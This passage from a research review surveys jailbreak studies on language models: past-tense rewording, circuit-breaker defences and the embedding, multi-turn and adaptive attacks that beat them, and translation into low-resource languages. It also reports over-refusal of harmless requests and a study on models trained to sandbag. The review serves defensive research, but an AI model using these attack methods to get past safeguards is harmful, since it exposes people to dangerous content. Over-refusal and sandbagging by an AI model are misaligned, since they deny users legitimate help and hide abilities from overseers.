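The middle column resembles the pattern from 2024. Asking a question adds 38 points, and putting it in the past tense adds another 20, while the future tense adds only 2. Training on mixed forms removed nearly all the difference between the questions, but the model became worse at refusing plain instructions. This is much better evidence for mismatched generalization than the original fine-tuning fix, because the researchers controlled the form of the safety examples from the start.

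The first column complicates the explanation because, even without safety examples, past-tense questions succeeded 17 points more often than present-tense ones, close to the 20-point gap in the middle column. Narrow safety training seems to have preserved an existing difference between the tenses rather than created it. The larger bias in real training data is also towards instructions in general. In three public collections, the user's message ended with an instruction in 59% to 87% of examples, but the safety examples in two of them were more evenly balanced.

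Klerings and colleagues then trained probes on the models' internal representations to distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones on similar topics. The probes were about 70% accurate whatever the grammatical form. That is not very accurate, but the consistency suggests that the models still represent a request's harmfulness after it is reworded. If so, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's suggestion about distinct representations needs refining, because the difference is in how the models represent grammar, and they represent harmfulness in much the same way throughout.

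For a possible cause, the researchers started from the refusal direction in Gemma-2 2B and worked backwards. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of simpler features, each with its own direction *d*. If *R* is the score along the refusal direction, the quantity

*d* · ∇*R*

estimates how much strengthening a feature in an early layer would raise *R* later on. Among the features with high values, the researchers looked for ones related to grammar, and chose one whose automatically generated label described commands and imperative verbs.

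Strengthening this feature made the model refuse all the harmful requests it had previously answered when they were put in another grammatical form, compared with an average of 18% for random features. It also made the model refuse about half to two-thirds of the similar-looking harmless requests it had answered.

The reverse experiment is closer to what an attacker does, since rewording an instruction as a question should weaken a feature that responds to commands. Weakening the feature directly produced harmful answers to only 8 of the 100 instructions, while past-tense questions got harmful answers to 17. The feature is plausibly part of why the past tense works, but other differences between instructions and past-tense questions must matter too. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, strengthening similar features also induced refusal reliably, while weakening them suppressed it much less often.

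### Past-tense attacks on newer models

The attack still worked on leading models in 2025, though developers had had plenty of time to train against it. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 that summer, both were generally robust, but the past-tense attack succeeded most often. OpenAI's o3 resisted it better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed much more consistently. OpenAI gave no separate success rate for this attack, and warned that its automated grader made many mistakes, especially when a model redirected a request without bluntly refusing.

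*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, December 2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus on 60 requests in English and Hausa. Past-tense versions succeeded 84.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the present tense and 42.8% for the future. The three models' past-tense rates were within six percentage points of each other.

These figures are not comparable with those from 2024. Many of the requests concerned topics such as cheating in exams, which models often discuss anyway, and the high present-tense rate leaves less room for tense to matter. Still, each version got only one attempt, and a 24-point increase is large. The future tense made models more cautious than the present tense, whereas in 2024 it usually made them less cautious. One likely reason is that the 2024 comparison also turned instructions into questions and allowed 20 attempts.

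*PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) extended the attack to image generators, using past-tense requests as the first step of a longer attack, and again found the future tense less effective. The paper gives conflicting success rates for the same models, and the attack's later steps make it hard to tell how much the tense contributed.

### The verdict on the past-tense attack

Neither shallow alignment nor the refusal direction gave a reason to try changing the tense of a request. Both explanations had been public for only weeks, but more time would not have helped. Mismatched generalization was a better guide to this kind of attack, but it was too broad to count as anticipating it.

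The work by Park and colleagues and Klerings and colleagues counts as "explained afterwards", and the explanation is incomplete. The attention heads that Park and colleagues identified account for a minority of the attack's success. Klerings and colleagues give stronger evidence that grammar affects refusal while leaving the model's recognition of harm largely intact, but they found that weakening the command feature reproduces only part of the effect. Their method used the refusal direction, which helped them look for a cause, but the attack had already shown them what to look for two years earlier.

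## Mid-2024: rerouting harmful representations, and the attacks that broke it

The past-tense attack worked because models refused a request in one wording and answered it in another. A defence that acted on what happens inside a model as it produces harmful text, regardless of the request's wording, might avoid this problem. In June 2024, a month before the past-tense paper, Zou, Phan and colleagues presented such a defence in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They argued that the representation behind a harmful output is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it", and they called their method "attack-agnostic".

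If the claim about activations was right, even jailbreaks that nobody had invented yet should fail. Few researchers have drawn such a clear prediction about jailbreaks from a claim of this kind.

Zou and colleagues were optimistic for two reasons. First, a harmful request can be phrased in endless ways, but they thought harmful outputs were a much better-defined set, so a defence aimed at outputs would not need to recognise every possible input. Second, a model writes its reply one token at a time, so an attack has to keep working throughout the reply, and the defence gets a new chance to interrupt it at each token.

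### How rerouting works

Zou and colleagues call their approach *circuit breaking*, after the switch that cuts the power when an electrical circuit overloads. Their main version, *representation rerouting*, fine-tunes a chat model on two sets of text. The *circuit breaker set* contains harmful requests and harmful answers. The researchers generated these with a model that had no safeguards, then removed examples that closely resembled their test requests. The *retain set* contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous and, for Llama 3, extra refusal examples.

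A frozen copy of the original model serves as a reference. For each harmful example, the training program compares the new model's activations with those of the frozen copy and calculates

rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity of new and original activations).

The loss applies the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to the cosine similarity between the original and new activations. Suppose the original activation is (3, 4). If the new model produces (4, 3), the similarity and the loss are both 0.96. If it produces (4, −3), the two activations are at right angles and the loss is zero. An activation of (−3, −4) points the opposite way, with a similarity of −1, but its loss is also zero. Training therefore turns harmful activations until they are at right angles to the originals, and turning them further doesn't reduce the loss.

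For examples in the retain set, the program calculates

retain loss = distance between new and original activations.

This is stricter than comparing directions. An activation of (6, 8) points the same way as (3, 4) but is twice as long, so its retain loss is 5.

The program adds the two losses with weights that change during training. At step *t* of *T*, the rerouting loss has weight α(1 − *t*/2*T*) and the retain loss has weight α*t*/2*T*. For Llama 3 the researchers set α to 10, so the weights are 10 and 0 at the start, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 and 5 at the end. Training begins by disrupting the harmful activations and gradually gives more weight to keeping the harmless ones intact.

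Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and training took 20 minutes on one graphics processor. When the trained model starts a harmful answer, its later layers receive activations they cannot use, so the output usually becomes gibberish. The model can still write a refusal in normal English when a request is plainly harmful, because the retain set includes refusals.

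The circuit breaker set for Llama 3 also included harmful answers with the requests removed. Llama 3 would normally refuse those requests, so the researchers removed them to reach the activations that matter once an attacker has got past refusal. Adding these answers lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) across six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

### The first results

The researchers tested the rerouted model on HarmBench requests. They also tested Cygnet, a version of the same Llama model that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations. Cygnet came from Gray Swan AI, where several of the researchers worked. The table gives some of the attack success rates, in per cent.

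| Attack | Original Llama-3-8B | Rerouted | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Rewording by another language model | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial suffix | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Prefilling | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Adding a direction to the activations | 91.2 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| Embedding attack | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| Average of all ten conditions | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

The rerouted model's scores on standard tests of ability fell by less than 1%. The training examples included none of these attacks, though the researchers used some ready-made attacks from HarmBench when choosing their training settings.

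A comparison on another model, Mistral-7B, gives the best support for the claim of generality. R2D2 is a version of Mistral trained specifically against adversarial suffixes. Suffixes succeeded on 7.8% of requests to R2D2, slightly less than the 11.2% for the rerouted Mistral. But prefilling succeeded 46.9% of the time on R2D2 and only 4.9% of the time on the rerouted model.

The success against prefilling is a little less surprising than it looks, at least for Llama 3, because the circuit breaker set included harmful answers with no request before them, which are quite similar to the text an attacker prefills. When Zou and colleagues prefilled one harmful opening, the rerouted model's activations from layer 10 onwards moved sharply away from the original model's while it was still reading the prefilled words.

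On Mistral, however, disguising the spelling of one word in that opening delayed the rerouting until the model had begun to write, though it still worked.

### Stronger searches in July 2024

The first serious challenge was the embedding attack. A model converts each input token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, before the first layer. Someone with the weights can skip the tokens and search directly for embeddings that make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. These embeddings don't have to match any text a person could type, so the search has far more freedom than a search for a suffix.

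In July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler repeated this attack on the rerouted models that Zou and colleagues had released. They found the original version very sensitive to its settings. Changing the search procedure and its starting point raised the ASR from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama 3 and from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral, without using more compute. When they also generated several replies for each attack, the ASR reached 100% on both models.

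The extra attempts explain part of the last step but none of the first. The original test result evidently depended on how weak the search was as well as how strong the defence was.

The 100% figure has two caveats. First, models without the defence are also vulnerable: even the weaker search had succeeded on 80.4% of requests to the original Llama 3. Second, an attacker who can insert arbitrary numbers into a model has far more access than a user of a chat service, and Zou and colleagues themselves call this form of attack unrealistically strong. Even so, the result removed part of their evidence that the method would withstand unforeseen attacks, because they had presented this attack as a stand-in for the worst case and reported a low success rate.

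Thompson and Sklar reported further problems the same month in *Breaking Circuit Breakers*. The suffix search in the original tests had tried to elicit a standard agreeable opening. Thompson and Sklar instead targeted an opening that went straight into the answer, and found the rerouted model moderately vulnerable. They also used a newer search guided by a model's activations, which defeated the defence easily even when the attack had to be fluent text. That search needs access to the weights, but it produces an ordinary prompt.

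One commenter objected that the experiment with different openings used a single request and tailored the attack to it. This is a fair objection to using the experiment to estimate how often the attack works. Thompson and Sklar replied that they needed only four tries to find an opening that worked.

Thompson and Sklar also questioned how much usefulness the model had kept. Zou and colleagues had tested over-refusal on 500 harmless requests from real conversations and found that rerouting raised the refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2%. Thompson and Sklar used a collection of harmless requests that sound suspicious, and found that the rate rose from 4% to 38.5%. In the comments on *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, one participant reported that the rerouted model refused to help a user with Covid get treatment "without breaking the law". Another pointed out that the model also rejected harmful requests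 that contained no obviously harmful words, so it wasn't just reacting to particular words. Some of the gain in safety therefore came from refusing more often, as with the fine-tuning fix for the past-tense attack.

### Conversations instead of single messages

All the attacks described so far need special access or a computer search. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, published in August 2024, Li, Han and colleagues asked experienced testers to jailbreak defended models by chatting with them. The testers saw only the chat and could not prefill replies. Up to three people tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, with up to 30 minutes per attempt. An attempt counted as a success only if the tester, a second person and a judge model all classified the reply as harmful.

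The researchers tested four defences, all built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and compared the testers with six automated single-message attacks. In the "automated" column, a request counts as broken if any of the six worked.

| Defence | ASR, people (%) | ASR, automated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | 51.7 | 8.3 |
| Cygnet | 70.4 | not tested |
| Training against disturbed activations | 75.4 | 10.0 |
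| Training to refuse later in a reply | 87.9 | 68.3 |

The rerouting defence generalised across automated attacks much as Zou and colleagues had predicted. An independent group ran six such attacks, including some that were not in the original paper, and none succeeded on more than 5.4% of requests.

People did far better, and about 92% of their successful HarmBench attacks took more than one message. Successful attacks took an average of 13.9 minutes on the rerouted model and 16.5 minutes on Cygnet. The shallow alignment account suggests teaching a model to refuse partway through a reply as a remedy, but the model trained that way, shown in the last row of the table, was the easiest of the four for people to jailbreak.

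Li and colleagues warn against comparing the results of human and automated attacks directly. The human testers could send unlimited messages within the time limit and adjust the randomness of the replies. The automated attacks used only one message, but some had access to the model's weights. Human testers also cost far more than programs, so a comparison at equal cost might look different. But 30 minutes is a tight limit for someone who wants the answer to one particular request.

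The 70.4% figure for Cygnet needs extra care. Li and colleagues tested the model through Gray Swan's API and did not run automated attacks on it themselves, and their system prompt may have differed from the one in the original tests. Gray Swan's chat interface ended the conversation when a circuit breaker was triggered, so the 70.4% includes only successes before that point. Counting later successes would raise it to 77.5%.

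Even so, the testers found Cygnet easier to jailbreak than the related open rerouted model, although Cygnet had done at least as well on every attack in the original paper. The group of testers changed during the project, which might explain part of the difference. Still, low success rates for automated attacks were evidently a poor guide to how well the models would resist attacks by people.

The testers' comments suggest why the rerouted model failed. Several said that particular words triggered the gibberish, and that they got further by replacing those words or gradually introducing new terms for the same things. One complained that a general question about what doctors do could produce gibberish as soon as the reply mentioned disease. These are impressions from an optional survey, but they fit a defence that reacts partly to vocabulary. A defence that recognised the harmful content itself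 would have reacted to the new terms too.

July's better-tuned search and the testers' conversations are both forms of *adaptive evaluation*, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence instead of repeating attacks designed for other models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Against circuit breakers, they succeeded on every HarmBench request they tried.

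### Rerouting and the past tense

If the representation behind a harmful answer is the same however the attacker phrases the request, rerouting it should also stop past-tense attacks. Park and colleagues tested circuit breakers against these attacks as a comparison for their own repair, and the results differed greatly between models.

| Model | Past-tense ASR, before → after rerouting | Over-refusal, before → after rerouting |
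|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 → 0 | 28.9 → 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 → 47 | 12.9 → 13.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 → 36 | 70.5 → 71.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28 → 20 | 43.5 → 43.1 |

The zero for Llama is much less impressive than it looks. On a related test of openly toxic requests, the rerouted Llama refused 85.1%, slightly fewer than before rerouting. It therefore refused harmless requests that sounded suspicious about as often as toxic ones. A model that no longer distinguishes the two will resist the past-tense attack, and most other attacks, without detecting anything about them.

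On the other three models, neither the attack's success rate nor over-refusal changed much, probably because the training barely rerouted their harmful representations. If so, these results provide little evidence about whether successful rerouting would stop the attack.

The comparison also doesn't test an unseen attack, because Park and colleagues included past-tense versions of requests from the same public collection in the circuit breakers' training data. Even with this direct exposure to the attack, the method had only a small effect on Qwen. But they had adapted it to new models and data, so the problem may be their adaptation rather than rerouting itself. The table is therefore weak evidence for or against the claim that rerouting is attack-agnostic.

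### A false premise or a narrow training set?

Conversations may have defeated rerouting because the internal representation of a harmful reply depends on what leads up to it, contrary to the method's premise. Or there may be a common representation across contexts that rerouting missed because the training examples were too narrow.

The most useful evidence comes from *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025), which studied Crescendo, an attack that approaches a harmful topic over several messages. Rerouting only modestly reduced the success rate of an automated version, from 64.2% of conversations with the original Llama-3-8B to 54.2% with the rerouted one.

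To see why, Bullwinkel and colleagues took five conversations that had jailbroken the rerouted model and varied how much of each came before the final harmful reply. They kept the reply itself fixed, so any change in its activations had to come from the context.

They measured the change with probes trained on Zou and colleagues' own harmful and harmless examples. The probes classified tokens in new single-message examples with over 99% accuracy. When the researchers showed the model only the last message and the reply, the probes usually classified a fairly large share of the reply's tokens as harmful. Adding one earlier exchange usually reduced that share sharply, and with the full conversation, the probes classified most of the tokens as harmless. Replacing the conversation with a direct request for the same material raised the share classified as harmful again.

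The original Llama showed the same pattern, so rerouting did not create it. The probes also gave nearly identical results when the researchers pasted the whole conversation into one user message, so the pattern did not depend on the back-and-forth of a chat. It seems to depend instead on the harmless-looking material before the reply. In some conversations the model's own earlier answers contributed, and in others the effect appeared to come mostly from the user's messages.

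Taken literally, then, the premise is false. It could hardly have been exactly true, because a transformer's activation at each token depends on all the text before it. Zou and colleagues needed only a weaker version, in which harmful replies share some feature that persists when the context changes. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results also count against that version for the features that separate harmful from harmless text in single-message examples.

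But the probes and the rerouting both learned from the same narrow data. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may respond to some other difference between those examples and Crescendo conversations, so a reply classified as "harmless" might only be unlike the harmful examples the probe had seen. The model could then still represent the harm in another way, and rerouting trained on better examples might have redirected that representation. Five conversations with one type of attack are also a small basis for a general conclusion.

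There is direct evidence that the range of harms covered in training mattered. Zou and colleagues had trained separate models on six categories of harm and tested each one on the others. Each model was strong in its own category, but its protection in the others depended largely on how similar they were to it. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities helped more widely than training on cybercrime alone. This already gave some reason to doubt that the method would work on every kind of harmful output, though the result concerned the subject of a request, not the form of the attack.

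The attack success rates that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured also varied by subject. Rerouting cut the rate from 55.6% to 7.1% for a request about an incendiary weapon, but the rate rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for a request about modifying a firearm. They suggest the firearm request may have been unlike anything in the circuit breaker set. The rise could also be chance, since there were only about 20 conversations per request and model.

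Adding long conversations to the circuit breaker set and then testing the model on a quite different attack could separate the two explanations. If the model resisted that attack, the training set was the main problem. If every new type of attack needed its own examples, a common representation would have little practical value, and rerouting would amount to training against known attacks. The existing evidence fits a mixture of the two, in which context changes the representation of a harmful reply and the training examples covered too few contexts.

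### What the defence achieved

One possible argument for rerouting is that a defence can be worth having if it makes attacks harder, even when it does not stop them. A commenter on *Breaking Circuit Breakers* argued this in 2024. The commenter would count it as a very strong result if the suffix search needed four times as many runs per success, with a target chosen by hand for each request.

How much harder jailbreaking became depends on the attacker. Someone using the standard automated attacks of 2024 would have had to replace most of them, while someone using Crescendo would have noticed little difference. A skilled person needed about 14 minutes for a successful attack, which is a real obstacle to mass misuse but hardly to a person who badly wants one answer. The same comment thread contained a report that someone had jailbroken Cygnet in three hours.

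Rerouting also seems to resist some manipulation by people who have the model's weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes tests on models trained to hide an ability. A fixed edit to the activations recovered 99% of the ability in an ordinary model of this kind but none in a rerouted one, where fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The paper's explanation is that rerouting acts afresh each time the model processes text, and so undoes any fixed change made earlier in the network. This fits Zou and colleagues' finding that adding a direction to the activations seldom worked on their rerouted Llama. The paper does not claim that rerouting resists embedding attacks that search separately for each input, and these do defeat it.

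The verdict on both the embedding attack and multi-turn conversations is "contradicted", because Zou and colleagues' account implied that such attacks should fail, and they succeeded. Both kinds of attack were already public in June 2024, so anticipating them did not require imagining something new.

The case is clearest for the embedding attack, which Zou and colleagues had tested and reported as largely defeated. They have a partial defence on multi-turn attacks, because their paper's closing section claims robustness only for single-turn chats. But they argued that the harmful representation does not depend on the attack, and their argument makes no exception for attacks that take several messages.

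## 2025: an internal explanation for translation attacks known since 2023

Conversations got past rerouting by changing the text before a harmful reply. An attacker can also translate a request. Yong, Menghini and Bach tested this in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (October 2023), six months before Arditi and colleagues announced the refusal direction.

### Translation as a jailbreak

Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into 12 languages, gave them to GPT-4, translated the replies back into English, and sorted the replies by hand. The table gives the results, in per cent, for English and the four *low-resource languages* (languages with little text available for training).

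| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |

At least one of the four languages worked on 79% of the requests. Allowing four attempts raises the figure, but four high-resource languages (Chinese, Arabic, Italian and Hindi) together reached only 11%, so the number of attempts explains little of the gap.

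Many of the replies in the "unclear" column only identified the language or translated the request back into English, as in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. A judge that counted every reply except a refusal as a success would have given Hmong a success rate of 95% instead of 29%.

Yong and colleagues saw the attack as a case of mismatched generalization, the idea from *Jailbroken* that models understand many kinds of text that their safety training neglects. They added that they had shown that translation gets past GPT-4's safeguards but could not explain why, since they could not look inside the model.

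### One direction for many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues published the best-known internal explanation, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, 19 months later, in May 2025. They translated Arditi and colleagues' requests into 13 languages and extracted a refusal direction from each language in the same way, by subtracting average activations.

Removing the English direction made models answer most harmful requests in all 14 languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, usually raising compliance to around 90% or more whatever the language of the request. The directions were also nearly parallel. A model therefore seems to use much the same internal signal to refuse in Korean as in English.

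But the models were much less safe in some of these languages than in others. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 25.0% in Japanese, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers. Even Gemma-2-9B, the safest of the three models compared, complied with 0.4% in English and 56.6% in Yoruba.

Removing the direction showed that refusals in every language depend on it, but not that harmful requests in every language activate it. Someone who saw only these results could easily have missed that difference and expected that training a model to refuse in English would protect all the other languages.

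The way Wang and colleagues extracted the directions adds to this problem. Before averaging, they discarded harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse. This is sensible when looking for a refusal signal, but it means the Yoruba direction came from the requests the model was most likely to refuse in Yoruba. Parallel directions among those requests are weak evidence about the ones they discarded.

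### Does poor separation explain the failures?

Wang and colleagues attributed the failures to models separating harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, which weakens the signal that should trigger refusal. They did not claim that a shared direction makes all languages equally safe.

They measured separation with the *silhouette score*. For each request, let *a* be its average distance from other requests of its own kind (harmful or harmless) and *b* its average distance from the other kind. The score is

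(*b* − *a*) / (the larger of *a* and *b*).

If *a* is 2 and *b* is 4, the score is 0.5. The average over all requests is close to 1 when the two groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. The table compares this average with the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B: separation | Llama-3.1-8B: compliance (%) | Gemma-2-9B: separation | Gemma-2-9B: compliance (%) |
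|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 1.9 | 0.306 | 0.4 |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 82.9 | 0.230 | 56.6 |
| Thai | 0.241 | 10.0 | 0.276 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 11.9 | 0.283 | 3.1 |
| German | 0.218 | 3.5 | 0.288 | 1.4 |

If poor separation caused the failures, languages with higher separation should have lower compliance, but on Llama they mostly don't. Yoruba has the second-best separation and by far the highest compliance, while German has the worst separation and the second-lowest compliance.

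A rank correlation puts a number on this. Order the five languages from best to worst separated, and again from safest to least safe. English, Thai and Chinese hold the same place in both lists. Yoruba falls from second to fifth, and German rises from fifth to second. With *d* as each language's change of place, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / [5 × (5² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 18)/120 = 0.1.

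A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The same calculation gives 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.0 for Gemma, though adding the three other languages that Wang and colleagues measured lowers Gemma's value to about 0.8.

Wang and colleagues noticed the problem with Yoruba. They attribute its moderate score to harmful requests that form a compact group but are poorly separated from the harmless ones. This is plausible, because the silhouette score rewards compactness as well as distance. But then the score isn't a reliable measure of separation, which the explanation depends on. Yoruba was also more than a slight exception, since it scored higher than German, Thai and Chinese on both Llama and Qwen.

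Another of their experiments supports the explanation better. They compared harmful requests that a model answered with ones that it refused, and calculated the average difference between their activations. Subtracting this difference from the activations of the answered requests made the models refuse at least 75% of them in each of the six languages tested. The activations of answered requests also tended to lie between those of the harmful and harmless groups. The position of a request's activations evidently affects whether the model refuses it, but the experiment did not include Yoruba.

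### A measure that includes the threshold

A more basic weakness of the silhouette score is that it doesn't measure where the two groups lie relative to the model's refusal threshold. In the earlier example, the model refuses anything scoring above 4 along the refusal direction, and harmful requests score about 6 and harmless ones about 1. If those are its scores in English, the scores in another language might be about 3 and −2. The gap is 5 in both languages, so the silhouette scores could be identical, yet the model would refuse nearly all the harmful requests in English and almost none in the other language.

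A better measure would score each request along the refusal direction and compare that score with the model's threshold for refusing. It could predict the model's safety in a given language only if the threshold were set without using the model's replies in that language.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto came closer to such a measure in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026). They extended Wang and colleagues' requests to 23 languages and tested Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of similar size. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones.

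They then built a single direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request still outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests scored lower in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones, as in the example above. The models often represented a request as harmful but didn't refuse it.

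A shifted score therefore explains many of the failures better than poor separation does, but it still doesn't forecast them. When Aziz and colleagues set a cut-off between harmful and harmless requests using only high-resource languages, it often transferred badly to low-resource ones, especially on Qwen and Llama. Adding one or two labelled examples of each kind from the new language often improved the cut-off, but someone who has those examples could send them to the model and see whether it refuses.

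How well the models recognise harm in these languages is also uncertain. The harmless requests in both studies came from a general collection of instructions, so a model could tell them from the harmful ones partly by topic. *Minionese*, a benchmark from July 2026, paired each harmful request with a harmless one of similar wording. Probes on its requests remained accurate in most languages but fell almost to chance for Yoruba and Zulu in the models' later layers. Aziz and colleagues found scores well above chance even in their weakest languages, though in earlier layers. Both results could be right if the models recognise alarming topics in Yoruba more reliably than harmful intentions.

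### Adding the direction back

Wang and colleagues raised the low scores by adding the English refusal direction while models processed requests in other languages. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced compliance to zero in most languages but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba, which suggests that low scores were not the only problem there.

Part of the reason may be that the amount added was too small. In the example, adding 3 to a score of 3 takes it past the threshold of 4, but adding 3 to a score of 0 does not. Aziz and colleagues found that low-resource languages needed larger additions before refusals peaked.

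They also tried a more selective repair, in which a classifier decided which requests needed the direction, helped by 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from about 10% to 13%. This is a good result for a method that doesn't retrain the model, but it left a third of harmful requests unrefused. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful requests to Qwen, but Qwen still answered well over half of those even with the direction added, so something after the harm signal must also fail in such cases.

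*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about Sarvam-30B, an Indian model for English and the major Indian languages. Its harm directions in English and five Indian languages were almost parallel in the middle layers, but the components that later produced a refusal differed between languages. Adding the harm direction at every step of the reply made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered.

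### How universal is the direction?

Of the 14 languages Wang and colleagues tested, only Yoruba was clearly low-resource, so their evidence for universality came mostly from well-resourced languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik.

| Language | Separation | Compliance (%) | Compliance after adding the English direction (%) |
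|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9 | not reported |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7 | 1 |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5 | not reported |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0 | 43 |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9 | 41 |

Here separation tracks safety well, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Together with the result for Gemma, this suggests that Wang and colleagues' explanation is partly right. But the measure works on two models and fails on two others, so it isn't reliable enough to use on a fifth.

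The directions were less universal than before. Removing the English direction still produced almost complete compliance in every language tested, but only the Belarusian direction was nearly parallel to it, and removing the Bashkir or Tajik direction had little effect. Ivanova also found that the Bashkir direction resembled the English one more closely in later layers than in the layer used for the experiment, so comparing directions at only one layer can miss a similarity.

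In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) worked with native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili to measure how much of the English refusal signal remained when harmful requests were in those languages. In their main comparison, at layer 16, it was under 10% for every combination of model and language except Swahili on Llama, where it was about 27%. They take this as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm in these languages. The same caution applies here, because they did not study the models' replies and so don't show how often the weak signal led to a harmful answer. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found that a language-independent refusal mechanism exists in some model architectures but breaks down in others, which may explain part of the disagreement.

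### Mixed languages and borrowed alphabets

*Minionese* also tested other ways of changing a request's language. It covered 18 languages and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. As expected, plain translation worked better in less-resourced languages. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate was about 8% in the best-resourced languages and over 70% in the less-resourced ones, including 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. The benchmark counted every reply as a success unless it was a refusal or garbled text. This included coherent replies that didn't address the request, so some of these successes may resemble the unclear replies in Hmong.

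Writing a translated request in a different alphabet succeeded on Llama 97% of the time for Chinese and 99% for Korean, although the model usually refuses requests in those languages. It never succeeded for French. Mixing languages within a request worked at moderate to high rates across all four resource levels. The amount of training text in a language is therefore a poor guide to whether these attacks work.

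*Minionese* explains most failures much as Aziz and colleagues do: the model represents the harm, but too little of that signal lies along the refusal direction to reach the threshold for refusal. In the lowest-resource languages, the representation of harm also deteriorates.

If a strong harm signal leads to refusal, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. The paper found this pattern on Qwen, where the correlation across languages was +0.53, but found the opposite on Llama (−0.68) and Aya (−0.79). Its main internal measurements used plain translations, so they provide less support for its explanations of the other attacks.

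### Translation attacks on newer models

Translation alone has become much less effective against some commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, translated single requests into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu and tried them on seven models from five companies. Only DeepSeek's model exceeded a 10% success rate in any language, reaching 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. In 2023, other researchers measured a success rate of 83.5% in Swahili on GPT-3.5. The 2026 test used only 47 requests, chosen because they translated well.

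Conversations over several messages succeeded far more often, at 41.8% to 70.9% in Swahili. They worked even better in English (52.7% to 83.6%), so their effectiveness didn't come from changing the language. Success in Zulu rose from 49% to 62% when native speakers replaced Google Translate and adapted their messages to the replies, so poor translation had evidently made the attacks seem less effective than they could be.

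Other tests still find large gaps. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused all 100 harmful requests in English but only 7 in Somali. *LSR* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language, but it tested only 14 requests per language. Kompella and Mahajan found that Qwen3-30B-A3B complied with 7% of harmful requests in English and an average of 28% in Indian languages.

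Low success rates can be misleading too. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), attacks in Yoruba succeeded only 1% of the time on Qwen3 32B, because the model hardly understood the language. GPT-4o mini understood more, and attacks on it succeeded 41% of the time. As models improve in a language, they may therefore become less safe in it at first and safer later.

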